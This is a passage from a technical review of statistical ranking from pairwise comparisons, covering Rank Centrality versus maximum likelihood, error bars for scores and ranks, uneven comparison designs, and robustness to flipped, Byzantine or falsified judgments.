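In a simulation by Chen, Fan and colleagues, Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood found the top K about equally often. The simulation used 200 items, compared a quarter of the pairs 20 times each, and gave the ten best items a score of 1 and all the others the same lower score. With only two score levels, the dynamic range is the gap at the cutoff. If the gap is small, all scores are nearly equal and so are V and V̄, while if it is wide, the task is easy enough that both methods succeed.

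Chen, Gao and Zhang repeated the experiment with K = 50 and again found almost no difference. By their formula, recovery should become reliable at a log-score gap of about 0.38. At that gap, V̄_i exceeds V_i by only 0.6% for the items in the top group, which is far too small a difference to see in a plot of 100 runs.

They then kept the same numbers of items and comparisons but used more varied scores. In one set of runs, 25 items had a log-score of 10, the next 25 scored either 1 or 4 lower, another 75 scored Δ below those, and the last 75 scored 0. Another set varied the sizes of the groups, and a third drew the log-scores at random, from 6 to 10 for the top 50 and from 0 to 6 − Δ for the rest. In every case, maximum likelihood was better at finding the exact top 50 and got a smaller share of items wrong.

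The advantage was often large, but all of these runs had a log-score range of 10 (a dynamic range of about 22,000), so the best item would lose to the worst about once in 22,000 contests. Few real sets of items are that unequal, and the theorems assume a bounded range.

The formulas for single items show more clearly when the choice of method matters. In the four-level runs with a gap of 1, if the 25 best items are 4 higher in log-score than an item just above the cutoff, that item's V_i is about 9 and its V̄_i about 86. Rank Centrality then needs around nine times as many comparisons for the same precision. If the best items are only 1 higher, it needs about 20% more. Rank Centrality therefore does worst when a group of items is far above the cutoff.

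Without such a group, Rank Centrality needs only slightly more comparisons than maximum likelihood for items near the top. If 100 items have log-scores spaced evenly over a dynamic range of 10, it needs about 4% more for the item in tenth place, and about 7% more if the range is 100. The difference is larger for low scorers because they have many opponents far above them. For the last item, Rank Centrality needs 27% more comparisons with a range of 10, and more than three times as many as maximum likelihood with a range of 100. The case for maximum likelihood is therefore stronger when the goal is to find the ten worst items than when it is to find the ten best.

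### Closing the gap with a second pass

Rank Centrality loses precision only because of how it weights the comparisons, and Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* that one further pass fixes this. Their version of the walk weights each comparison between i and j by 1/f_ij. Any positive weights that are the same in both directions preserve detailed balance, so with exact BTL data the walk still returns the true scores. The choice of weights affects only the variance of the estimates, which is smallest when f_ij is proportional to w_i + w_j.

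The true scores are unknown, so the method estimates these weights from a first run with equal weights and then runs the walk again. For pairs, this second run is the second pass of I-LSR. With many items, the resulting estimates have the same variance as maximum likelihood estimates.

One correction is enough because errors in the weights have only a second-order effect. Each weight in the walk's balance equation multiplies a term that would be zero if the data were exact, so a small error in the weight changes the result by a small fraction of an already small amount. I-LSR's later passes bring the scores closer to the exact maximum-likelihood solution but hardly improve their accuracy when there are many items.

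Weights also matter when judges rank three items at a time. Fan and colleagues treat such a ranking as a choice of the best of three followed by a choice between the other two. If all items are equally good, weighting the two choices equally gives a variance about 4% above the minimum.

### What least squares needs

Less theory has been published on how many comparisons least squares needs. Chen, Fan and colleagues note that Rajkumar and Agarwal determined how many comparisons many methods need to recover the full order, but not how many they need to recover the top K. Two cases are simple enough to work out directly.

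If every pair has the same number of comparisons, HodgeRank with raw margins gives the same order as maximum likelihood. HodgeRank and counting wins therefore both need the same number of comparisons as maximum likelihood to find the top K, and in the worst case they need fewer than Rank Centrality whenever scores vary.

When many pairs are missing, HodgeRank needs log-odds margins to recover BTL scores. With L large, the log-odds for a pair have a variance of about 1/(L P_ij(1 − P_ij)). On a well-connected random graph, fitting scores to these margins with equal weights gives item i a variance of about

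[average over j of 1/(P_ij(1 − P_ij))] / (npL).

The number of comparisons least squares needs per item also grows like log n/Δ², but the constant is larger than for maximum likelihood unless all contests are equally close. If the log-scores are evenly spaced, least squares needs about 8% more comparisons than maximum likelihood for the item in tenth place when the dynamic range is 10, and about twice as many when it is 100. Weighting each margin by an estimate of P_ij(1 − P_ij) would remove the difference when L is large.

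Log-odds margins also need several comparisons per pair. With L = 1, every observed share is 0 or 1, so every margin is infinite. Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality can work with one comparison per pair, so a judge can compare a new pair each time.

### Error bars for scores

A ranking is more useful if it comes with margins of error. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, proved that under BTL the errors in both maximum-likelihood and Rank Centrality log-scores are approximately normal when there are many items. For maximum likelihood, with sums running over the items that i has met,

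error in θ_i ≈ Σ_j (f_ij − P_ij) / Σ_j P_ij(1 − P_ij),

where f_ij is the share of their comparisons that i won. The numerator is the item's surplus of wins over what its true score predicts. The opponents' scores also contain errors, but with many opponents these average out, so the leading term is the same as if the other scores were known. The standard error is

1 / √(L Σ_j P_ij(1 − P_ij)),

and the analyst can calculate it by putting the fitted scores into P_ij. An item with 100 comparisons against equally good opponents has a standard error of 0.2. Its 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.39, which means that its odds against any given opponent are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

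For Rank Centrality, the standard error is the square root of

Σ_j (w_j/w_i) / [L (Σ_j P_ji)²],

again summed over the item's opponents. It is never smaller than the one for maximum likelihood. Gao and colleagues also proved that maximum likelihood achieves the lowest possible constant for average error and that Rank Centrality does not. For the difference between two items, the variances simply add, because the errors of any fixed handful of items become independent as n grows.

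Earlier normality proofs applied only to much denser or more repetitive data. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved normality for maximum likelihood in 1999, but only when judges compare every pair. A later extension allowed missing pairs but still required p to be well above n^(−1/10), which is 25% of pairs even for a million items. Another covered sparse graphs but required more than (n log n)² comparisons of each chosen pair, which is over 200,000 when n is 100. The proof by Gao and colleagues requires only that np be large compared with (log n)^(3/2), and L can be 1.

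Proving normality requires showing that everything outside the leading term is small compared with that term. Leaving out one item at a time gives too weak a bound, so the proof extends the leave-one-out argument to leave out two items at a time, which gives a strong enough bound.

Gao and colleagues assume in their proofs that pairs are chosen at random, but they allow moderate variation in how often each pair is compared. Fan and colleagues proved normality for weighted spectral scores on a fixed comparison graph, including graphs where each pair is compared only once, as long as every item has enough comparisons. All of these intervals assume that BTL holds and that outcomes are independent. If the same few judges supply most of the votes, their shared habits make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

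### Error bars for ranks

An interval for an item's score does not directly give an interval for its rank, because the rank also depends on every other item's score. If two items are equally good, each will rank above the other in about half of all repetitions, however many comparisons each has.

Gao and colleagues build an interval for an item's rank by giving that item an ordinary confidence interval and every other item a slightly wider one. Items whose intervals lie entirely above that item's interval almost certainly rank higher, and those whose intervals lie entirely below it almost certainly rank lower. The item's rank is uncertain only relative to items whose intervals overlap its own.

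Fang and colleagues describe the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap as an effective method for this task, and Fan and colleagues use it with spectral scores. The method writes each score's error as a sum of contributions from single comparisons, then multiplies each contribution by a random draw from a standard normal distribution to simulate one set of errors. It records the largest error, measured in standard errors, among the differences between the item of interest and all the others. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima sets the width of the intervals for all the differences at once. If *a* of the *n* items are clearly better than the item of interest and *c* are clearly worse, its rank lies between *a* + 1 and *n* − *c*. The procedure is quick because the scores need no refitting.

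Rank intervals can be wide even with many comparisons. Suppose 100 items have log-scores spaced evenly over a dynamic range of 10, and there are 22,500 comparisons in total, or 450 per item. The middle item's estimated log-score has a standard error of about 0.10, and its difference from another item's estimate has a standard error of about 0.14. When all 99 differences are considered at once, another item's estimate has to be nearly 0.5 away before the order is clear. Neighbours are only 0.023 apart, so the middle item's rank interval extends about 20 places on either side, from roughly 30th to 70th. In the first row of the table, 22,400 comparisons were roughly enough to find the top ten, but only because that example had a gap of 0.5 at the cutoff.

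Fan and colleagues also adapt the bootstrap to test whether an item belongs in the top K, and whether its rank or the whole top K has changed between two datasets. In 2025, Min-ge Xie and a co-author published a newer approach called "repro samples", which builds rank intervals without relying on approximate normality. This could help when items have too few comparisons for the normal approximation to hold.

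## What happens when some pairs are compared far more than others?

Most results on sample size assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, but real comparisons tend to cluster. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, point out that chess players meet compatriots more often than foreigners, and that adding items halfway through a study leaves extra comparisons among the original ones. Comparisons on a leaderboard for AI models would also cluster if new models mostly faced other new models. Fang and colleagues add that uniform sampling doesn't capture the uneven degrees of real networks, where a few items have far more opponents than the rest.

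The errors are largest between clusters, as in the earlier example of two groups of chatbots joined by a single pair.

### Comparisons as resistors

An electrical circuit shows how large these errors are. Put a resistor between every two items that have met, with resistance

1 / (m_ij P_ij (1 − P_ij)),

where m_ij is their number of comparisons and P_ij is the probability that i beats j. With many comparisons, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ_i − θ_j is the effective resistance between i and j, which is what a meter would read with one probe on each item. Resistors in a chain add up, as errors do when the only link between A and C runs through B. Parallel routes lower the resistance, because each route gives separate evidence about the same difference.

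In this example, twenty equally good chatbots are ranked from 1,900 comparisons, divided equally among the pairs that are compared. Each P_ij is 1/2, so a pair compared m times acts as a resistor with resistance 4/m. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two log-scores, first as a root mean square over all 190 possible pairs and then for the worst pair. The last column, λ, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, with each edge weighted by its number of comparisons.

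| Design | Pairs in the design | Comparisons per pair | Typical standard error | Largest standard error | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Star around one baseline | 19 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 100 |
| Two groups of ten, one bridge | 91 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 3.5 |
| Path | 19 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 2.5 |

In the two-group design, each resistor has a resistance of about 0.192. The effective resistance between two items in the same group is only 0.038, because many parallel routes connect them. Between most items in different groups, the current crosses one group (0.038), the bridge (0.192) and the other group (0.038). The total is 0.268, which gives the standard error of 0.52. Reducing that error to 0.20 by repeating the whole design would take 6.7 times as many comparisons. For the two ends of the path, it would take 19 times as many.

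Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the error of least squares on log-odds margins can be bounded using the graph's average resistance. They give every compared pair a resistance of 1 and measure error by the angle between the estimated and true score vectors. The squared error is at most about b⁴ times the average resistance divided by L, where b is the dynamic range and L is the number of comparisons per pair. No method can do better than a constant times the average resistance divided by L. On a path, their bound on the unsquared error grows like √n, while the spectral-gap bound of Negahban and colleagues grows like n². The new bound applies only when L is large. On a well-connected graph, L must exceed the number of pairs in the design.

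### What the graph costs at best

Every design in the table gives 0.04 if the variance is averaged over the comparisons actually made instead of over all possible pairs. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved more generally that for any connected graph with N comparisons in total, the average squared error over the compared pairs is of order n/N. A check on held-out comparisons with the same mix of pairs will therefore hardly reveal a bottleneck. Predictions can be poor for all other pairs even when they are good for the pairs that judges usually see.

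The total squared error in the log-scores does depend on the graph. For scores within a fixed range, Shah and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood keeps it below a constant times n/λ, and that no method can guarantee less than a constant times n²/N. Since λ can't exceed 2N/(n − 1), a design is as good as possible, up to a constant, if its λ is within a constant factor of that maximum. The results for common designs are:

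| Design | Smallest total squared error that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Every pair, star, or sparse graph without bottlenecks | n²/N |
| Path, cycle, or two dense groups with one bridge | between n³/N and n⁴/N |

The eigenvalue λ is a crude guide to the error. In the example of the twenty chatbots, λ is 57 times smaller for the two groups than for the complete design, but the average variance is only about four times larger. The bound n/λ applies the worst direction's error to every direction, whereas a single bridge leaves only one direction weak, the difference in level between the groups. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the total error scales with the sum of 1/eigenvalue over the non-zero eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average resistance. The error would then scale as n³/N for both the path and the two groups. They proved the corresponding result for judges who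 report numerical margins with Gaussian noise.

In their simulations with six ways of drawing the true scores, the complete graph and the star had the smallest errors, and the path and the two-group design had the largest. When the number of comparisons is small, they recommend a graph without bottlenecks in which each item is compared with only a few others, because comparing every pair even once takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

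The star's good result depends heavily on BTL or a similar model. If we assume only that the better item wins each comparison with some fixed probability above one half, every item better than the baseline beats it equally often, so the star can't show which of them is best. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that this problem affects any connected graph with a large set of items that are never compared with each other, and even unlimited data do not determine the order of those items.

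### Can extra comparisons do harm?

The semi-random model in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a uniform design, an Erdős–Rényi graph. An adversary looks at the graph and adds any pairs it likes, but it can't remove pairs or influence the answers, which still follow BTL. The adversary is a mathematical device for covering every kind of uneven sampling in which each pair has at least probability p of appearing.

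Adding comparisons within groups can shrink the spectral gap of Rank Centrality's walk. For example, two groups each contain ten items, all equally good, and each group is split into halves of five. Each item is compared with the five items in the other half of its group and with one counterpart in the other group. The walk changes groups with probability 1/12 at each step, and its spectral gap is 0.17. If all 40 missing pairs within the groups are added, each item is compared with ten others instead of six, so the probability of changing groups falls to 1/20 and the gap to 0.10.

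The additions nevertheless lower the average variance of a score difference by 37% if every pair has the same number of comparisons. With maximum likelihood and plenty of data, honest additions can never increase the variance of any difference, just as an extra resistor never raises the resistance between two points. In this example, the smaller gap slows the walk and weakens the error guarantee, but the ranking gets more accurate.

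Rank Centrality can lose accuracy when scores are unequal, because it gives too much weight to comparisons with high-scoring items. Suppose an item has been compared many times with each of ten opponents as good as itself, whose scores are already known. Adding an eleventh opponent with ten times the item's score, compared equally often, raises the variance of the item's estimated log-score by 43%. Under maximum likelihood, the same addition lowers the variance slightly.

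### Reweighting for maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood lacked a good guarantee for uneven designs. Yang and colleagues note that one earlier bound for arbitrary graphs, when applied to a sparse uniform design, asks for up to n times as many comparisons as necessary. They obtain a much better guarantee by discounting some of the comparisons:

1. Give every compared pair a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights at each item add up to at most 2np.
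2. Among all such choices, look for the weights that make the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted Laplacian as large as possible.
3. Maximise the likelihood with each pair's contribution multiplied by its weight.

The method works without identifying which pairs the adversary added. Giving weight 1 to the original pairs and 0 to the rest would very probably satisfy the limits and produce an eigenvalue of at least np/2. The best weights must do at least as well, and an approximate solution comes within a constant factor. In each round, the algorithm finds the directions that the current weights constrain least, gives weight to the pairs that would help most there, and averages the result with those from earlier rounds. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of compared pairs. The weights must not depend on which item won, or they could bias the scores.

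With these weights, the largest error in any log-score is at most a constant times

b √(log n / (npL)),

provided that np is at least a constant times log n and npL is at least a constant times b⁴ log³ n. For a fixed dynamic range, this matches the best possible rate under uniform sampling. Finding the top K also takes the minimum number of comparisons, up to a constant, when the gap at the cutoff is below about 1/log n. For wider gaps, the requirement may exceed the minimum by a factor of up to log² n. The leave-one-out argument would not work here, because each weight depends on the whole graph. Yang and colleagues instead follow an iterative algorithm as it approaches the weighted estimate, and bound the error through effective resistances.

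The bound doesn't improve when the adversary adds comparisons. If p is 5% and the adversary fills in all the remaining pairs, the guarantee is still the one for a 5% sample. The analyst also has to supply a value for p, which is not given in real data. When BTL holds and comparisons are plentiful, down-weighting some of them loses information, so ordinary maximum likelihood is more precise. The simulation by Yang and colleagues compares weighted maximum likelihood on semi-random data with ordinary maximum likelihood on uniform data, so it doesn't show that the ordinary method would have done worse on the semi-random data.

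### Rank Centrality on uneven designs

Lee and colleagues studied Rank Centrality with a slightly weaker adversary, who sets the probability of each pair anywhere from p to 1 but doesn't see the graph first. They proved that the unmodified method has a relative entrywise error of at most

(c₁/γ + c₂) √(log n / (npL)),

where γ is a lower bound on the spectral gap of the exact walk and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The gap has to exceed γ with probability at least 1 − 1/n⁵. A further condition stops any item's comparisons from concentrating on a tiny share of the others. If γ stays fixed as n grows, the error shrinks at the same rate as under uniform sampling.

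Moderate clustering meets these conditions. In a stochastic block model, the items fall into a fixed number of equal groups, such as players grouped by country, and pairs within a group are more likely to be compared than pairs between groups. If they are more likely by at most a fixed factor, Rank Centrality keeps the uniform rate, up to a constant factor. The proof needs np to be at least log⁵ n, which is impossible below about 330,000 items, since np can't exceed n. Lee and colleagues attribute this requirement to a borrowed result about the eigenvalues of such graphs, and think the method itself may not need it.

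When the gap does vanish, they apply the weights of Yang and colleagues to the walk, multiplying the chance of moving between two items by the pair's weight. Because the weights are symmetric, the walk still recovers the true scores from exact BTL data. The guarantee matches the uniform rate if np is at least about √n. With 10,000 items, each item therefore needs about 100 opponents from the uniform part of the design, whereas the weighted maximum-likelihood result requires only a multiple of log n, where log n is about 9. The proof also requires at least 10,240b² comparisons of each pair, so it has little bearing on real sample sizes.

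The simulations use far less data. Lee and colleagues split n items, with n between 30 and 135, into three equal blocks and took the median of 25 runs. They compared every item in the first block with every other item in the first two blocks. They compared items in the third block with each other and with those in the second block with probability 2 log n/n, and never with those in the first. With 135 items, each item in the first block is compared with 89 others, and each item in the third with an average of about 6.5. As n grew, the spectral gap of the unweighted walk fell towards zero, while reweighting kept it roughly constant. Reweighting also reduced the largest error, especially for larger n, mainly by giving less weight to comparisons within the first block.

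On uniform random graphs, reweighting again widened the gap but did not reduce the error. This fits the earlier example, where the gap and the accuracy moved in opposite directions. When the items are equally good and each pair is compared many times, equal weights already give the smallest variance, so the improvement in the block simulation must come from unequal scores or few comparisons.

### When preferences are cyclic

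Under BTL, an uneven design affects the precision of the scores but not what they estimate. When preferences are cyclic, the design also affects what the scores estimate. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove that, as the number of comparisons grows without limit, least-squares scores for numerical margins approach the same values under every design only if the true margins have no cyclic part. Otherwise the limiting scores depend on which pairs the judges compared and how often.

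Suppose four items are compared without noise. Item 2 beats item 1 by a true margin of 2, items 1 and 2 each beat item 4 by 2, and the other three pairs are tied. The "path" in the table compares only 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4.

| Design | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| All six pairs, those on the path ten times as often | −0.87 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
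| The path only | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Item 4 comes last in the complete design and ties for first on the path. With all six pairs, HodgeRank separates out a cycle in which 1 beats 4, 4 beats 3, 3 beats 2 and 2 beats 1, each by 1. The path contains only three of these four links, which don't form a loop, so least squares treats them as real differences in quality. The path has a gradient share of 100%, so the problem can't be detected from its data. The middle row shows that the problem can occur even when every pair is compared, if some pairs have much more weight than others.

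The same dependence affects maximum likelihood whenever BTL is wrong. It also affects HodgeRank with raw margins when contests are one-sided, because those margins have a cyclic part even under BTL. Reweighting is therefore riskier than the theory suggests, since it changes only the precision if BTL holds but changes the scores that the method is estimating if preferences are cyclic.

If every pair has some data, one can average the results within each pair and then give all pairs equal weight. The scores no longer depend on how often each pair was compared, although pairs with few comparisons add more noise. If some pairs were never compared, the data can't show what scores comparing every pair would have given.

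### Checking a design

Most checks need only the table of how many times each pair will be compared, so the analyst can run them before paying for any judgments. The most useful is to compute the effective resistance between every two items, giving each pair with m planned comparisons a resistance of 4/m. The square roots of the effective resistances are the expected standard errors of the score differences if all the items are equally good. The standard errors will be somewhat larger if scores vary. For a few hundred items, this takes one matrix inversion. Large values between two blocks of items reveal a bottleneck.

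New comparisons should go across the bottleneck, preferably spread over many different pairs. Adding 190 comparisons to the two-group design, a 10% increase, lowers the largest standard error from 0.52 to 0.49 if they are spread evenly over the existing pairs, to 0.31 if they all go on the bridge, and to 0.23 if they are used to compare nine new pairs of counterparts across the groups, 21 times each.

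Comparing new pairs across the two groups also lets the analyst check for errors. If only one pair connects the groups, no loop passes through it, so the fitted scores reproduce its margin exactly, however wrong it is. With ten connecting pairs, the analyst can see whether they all imply the same difference between the groups.

For Rank Centrality, the ratio of the largest to the smallest number of opponents is also worth checking, since a high ratio slows the random walk and weakens the method's guarantees. After collecting the comparisons, the analyst can fit the scores twice, first weighting pairs by their number of comparisons and then equally. If the order changes by more than the standard errors can explain, a single set of scores probably doesn't describe the preferences, and the ranking partly reflects the choice of pairs.

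## What do wrong or hostile judgments do to the ranking?

Even when pairs are sampled evenly, some judgments can be wrong, and the basic methods treat them like correct ones. Random label flips occur when a careful judge occasionally presses the wrong button. A minority of judges may answer carelessly or dishonestly throughout. Recording errors or tampering can also make every result for certain pairs false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts random annotation errors with deliberate attacks, in which someone chooses which judgments to falsify.

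### One false comparison

Suppose i beat j, but the record shows that j beat i. This error lowers the estimated score gap θ_i − θ_j by about R_ij, the effective resistance between i and j in the resistor network described earlier. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, approximate a single comparison's effect on maximum-likelihood scores by multiplying the slope of its log-likelihood by the inverse of the curvature matrix. That matrix is the network's Laplacian, so the effect depends on R_ij. Removing the true result lowers the gap by about (1 − P_ij)R_ij, and adding the false one lowers it by about another P_ij R_ij.

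The same reasoning works for the other methods, with different resistors.

| Method | Resistor between i and j | Shift in the score difference from one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1/[m_ij P_ij(1 − P_ij)] | about R_ij |
| Least squares, raw margins | 1/m_ij | exactly 2R_ij |
| Least squares, log-odds | 1/m_ij | about R_ij/[f_ij(1 − f_ij)] |
| Rank Centrality (log-scores) | (w_i + w_j)/(w_i w_j) | about (w_i + w_j)R_ij/m_ij |

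Here m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and f_ij is the share that i won. The Rank Centrality formula comes from its balance equations, assuming the other data are close to BTL.

If all items are equally good and every pair has the same number of comparisons, the four shifts are equivalent. The raw-margin shift is half as large as the others, but raw margins are also half as large in close contests. With twenty chatbots and ten comparisons of every pair, R_ij is 0.04 under maximum likelihood. Two chatbots whose log-scores differ by 0.1 would therefore swap places after three flips among the 1,900 comparisons. In the earlier design of two groups joined by one bridge, a single flip on the bridge shifts one whole group by about 0.19 relative to the other.

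The methods differ more when items are unequal. One changed result moves a log-odds margin most when the contest is one-sided. Rank Centrality gives extra weight to high scorers, which magnifies the effect of false wins over strong opponents. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, a false win over an opponent with ten times the item's score raises the item's log-score 5.5 times as much as a false win over an equal. Under maximum likelihood, both raise it by the same amount. Rank Centrality also uses shares of wins rather than counts, so one false vote on a pair compared once changes that pair's share as much as a hundred false votes on a pair compared a hundred times.

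None of these methods gives a result less weight because it looks wrong. Random flips partly cancel out, but errors from a biased judge or a falsified pair can all shift the scores in the same direction, so even small shifts add up.

### Reversing one result among the three answers

A beat C 6 to 4 in the original record. If two of those votes change, C beats A 6 to 4.

| Method | Original scores of A, B, C | Scores with the A–C result reversed |
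|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.537, 0.264, 0.199 | 0.429, 0.286, 0.286 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.540, 0.239, 0.221 | 0.424, 0.271, 0.305 |
| HodgeRank, log-odds, as shares | 0.549, 0.252, 0.199 | 0.449, 0.271, 0.280 |
| HodgeRank, raw margins | 0.267, −0.067, −0.200 | 0.133, −0.067, −0.067 |

B still beats C 7 to 3, but two methods now tie them and the other two rank C higher. The gradient share of the raw margins falls from 62% to 14%, a sign that something may be wrong. The drop doesn't identify the false pair, because least squares spreads the remainder equally over all three edges.

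### Random flips

If each result flips independently with probability ε, a true win probability P becomes

P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

A flip rate of ε multiplies every expected raw margin by 1 − 2ε. Least-squares scores on raw margins shrink by the same factor, so with unlimited data their order doesn't change. But recovering that order takes more comparisons, because the sampling noise doesn't shrink with the differences between scores. For close contests, a flip rate of 10% requires about 1.56 times as many comparisons.

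Methods that recover BTL scores can get the order wrong even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, where X was better than Y, X beat Z 98% of the time, Y beat V 80% of the time, and V beat Z 80% of the time. When 10% of judgments are flipped, these rates become 88.4%, 74% and 74%, and the implied odds of beating Z are 7.6 to 1 for X and 8.1 to 1 for Y. Maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality and HodgeRank with log-odds then all rank Y above X. The flips distort X's record most because it was the most one-sided. If the flip rate is known, the analyst can avoid this error by fitting P′ instead of P.

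### A minority of bad judges

If a share η of the judges always vote for the worse item, the better item's expected share of wins falls from P to (1 − η)P. If 20% of judges do this, the expected majority favors the worse item whenever the better item would win less than 62.5% of honest votes. Independent random flips reverse an expected majority only if they affect more than half the votes.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, analyse Rank Centrality when some voters are "Byzantine", meaning they may behave arbitrarily and work together, and the rest follow BTL. Datar and colleagues prove that, for some true scores, a constant share of Byzantine voters causes an error that does not vanish as n grows. With a dynamic range of 10 and 20% Byzantine voters, the proven minimum error is only about 0.007% of the length of the score vector, so the paper's simulations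 are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

Their remedy, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, removes suspect voters separately for each item:

1. Choose L voters at random and ask each to compare the item with all its opponents. Record each answer as +1 or −1.
2. Choose a pattern of plus and minus signs, one sign per opponent. Multiply each voter's answers by the signs and add them up.
3. Find the median of these sums over the voters, and mark every voter whose sum is far from it.
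4. If too many voters are marked, remove them.
5. Repeat for every possible pattern of signs, then run Rank Centrality on the remaining votes.

An all-plus sign pattern catches voters who favour or oppose the item against every opponent. Mixed patterns catch voters who favour it against some opponents and oppose it against others. Honest voters' sums stay fairly close together because their errors are independent. A bad voter who answers much like an honest one can avoid removal but does little harm.

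With d opponents there are 2^d patterns, so checking them all is slow even on sparse graphs. A faster version splits the opponents into groups of about log₂ n and checks each group separately, in time proportional to n².

The guarantee holds for any share η below one half, provided that L is at least

18 d_max/(1 − 2η)²,

where d_max is the largest number of opponents. With 20% bad voters and at most 20 opponents per item, that is 1,000 votes per pair, while Rank Centrality on honest data can use a single vote per pair. The error is then at most

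480 b^(5/2) max( d_max/L, √(log L/d_min) ),

where b is the dynamic range and d_min is the smallest number of opponents. When b is 10, the factor in front is about 150,000. Extra votes per pair don't reduce the second term, so the bound is uninformative for datasets of ordinary size.

No method can reliably recover the scores if half the voters are bad. If half vote according to one set of scores and half according to another, the data look the same whichever half is honest. Any estimate must therefore be far from the truth in one of the two cases.

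With the theoretical thresholds, the fast filter removes no voters until there are more than about 10²¹ items, so below that it is identical to Rank Centrality. Datar and colleagues therefore used tighter thresholds in their experiments, which had 200 items and 100 votes per compared pair and were averaged over ten runs. When 30% of voters always chose the worse item, Rank Centrality's order was almost unrelated to the true one. This is because, by the arithmetic above, that share of bad votes reverses every honest majority below 71%, which covers about 60% of pairs when scores are drawn uniformly, as they were in this test. The filter had lower error than Rank Centrality against all four strategies tried. Its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality when the bad voters all followed one arbitrary order, the strategy that was most effective against the filter.

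Datar and colleagues also added simulated bad voters to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The filter usually reduced the error, though the order improved only slightly because several kinds were almost equally popular. They treated Rank Centrality's scores on the original data as the true scores, which favours the unfiltered method. A harder problem in real use is that a group that sincerely dislikes an item can look just like a group of bad voters, because the theory assumes that all honest voters share the same BTL scores.

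### Falsified pairs

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) considers an adversary who knows the true scores and all the data. The adversary can add pairs, delete them or change their results, so every result for a pair may be false. The results for the remaining pairs are uncorrupted and follow BTL.

Their main result is that, with unlimited comparisons of each honest pair, the true scores are identifiable if and only if honest pairs outnumber false ones across every cut, or division of the items into two groups. This condition is necessary because multiplying all the scores in one group by the same constant doesn't change the results within either group. Only comparisons across the cut can distinguish the original scores from the multiplied ones, and if at least half of the pairs across the cut are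 false, those comparisons aren't enough to identify the true scores.

Such corruption need not create a cycle. In an example with five items, changing three of the seven compared pairs turns true scores in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21 into scores in the ratio 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12. The first item moves from last place to second. All seven pairs fit the new scores perfectly, so the gradient share of the log-odds margins is 100%.

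With only these three answers, even one false pair can't be corrected. Each answer has only two opponents, so when one of A's results is false, one honest pair and one false pair connect A to the others. Unlimited votes would make the cycle clear but wouldn't show which of the three pairs caused it.

On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the cut condition limits the fraction of each item's pairs that can be false. The scores are very probably identifiable if that fraction is less than a quarter. If the adversary can falsify more than a quarter, some choice of pairs makes the scores unidentifiable. The limit is a quarter because, when the items are split into equal halves, about half of an item's opponents are in the other half, and corrupting just over half of those pairs is enough to break the condition. The condition is much stricter on graphs with bottlenecks. Agarwal and colleagues could not use the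 GIFGIF and YouTube datasets in their experiments because each had cuts where one false pair was enough to break the condition.

Their algorithm looks for false pairs with Kolmogorov's criterion, the rule that the odds round any cycle must multiply to 1 under BTL. A cycle that breaks the rule by more than sampling noise allows must contain a false pair. The algorithm has three stages:

1. List the inconsistent cycles with at most 4 + log n/log(np) pairs.
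2. Use a linear program to give each pair a suspicion between 0 and 1. The suspicions in each inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the total for any one item must stay below a limit. Among all solutions, choose the one with the least total suspicion.
3. Delete every pair whose suspicion is at least log(np)/(5 log n), and run Accelerated Spectral Ranking on the rest.

On an Erdős–Rényi graph with enough pairs, the method tolerates a false share of up to log(np)/(125 log n) among each item's pairs. With high probability, the sum of the absolute errors in the scores is then at most a constant times b² log b √(log n/L). The tolerated share is never more than 1/125, or 0.8%, so an item needs at least 125 opponents before the guarantee covers even one false pair.

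The method tolerated much more in practice. In one simulation with 50 items, about eight opponents per item and roughly 1,600 comparisons per pair, Agarwal and colleagues falsified between 5% and 25% of pairs to agree with one alternative set of scores. As the share of false pairs grew, errors rose steadily for both Accelerated Spectral Ranking and maximum likelihood, but filtering first kept the error almost unchanged until that share became large. Tests with added corruption on sushi preferences and Irish election ballots gave similar results.

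### Absolute errors and sparse outliers

With least squares, if every pair of n items has the same number of comparisons, an error in one pair's margin changes the difference between those two items' scores by 2/n of the error. This fraction is two-thirds with three items and half with four, and it stays the same however implausible the margin is.

Minimising absolute error instead of squared error gives much better protection. If a fourth answer, D, is added to the three, and the log-odds margins are exact for every pair except A–C, then each answer belongs to at least two exact pairs. However the four answers are split into two groups, more of the pairs between the groups are exact than false. The least-absolute fit reproduces all five exact margins and leaves the whole error on A–C.

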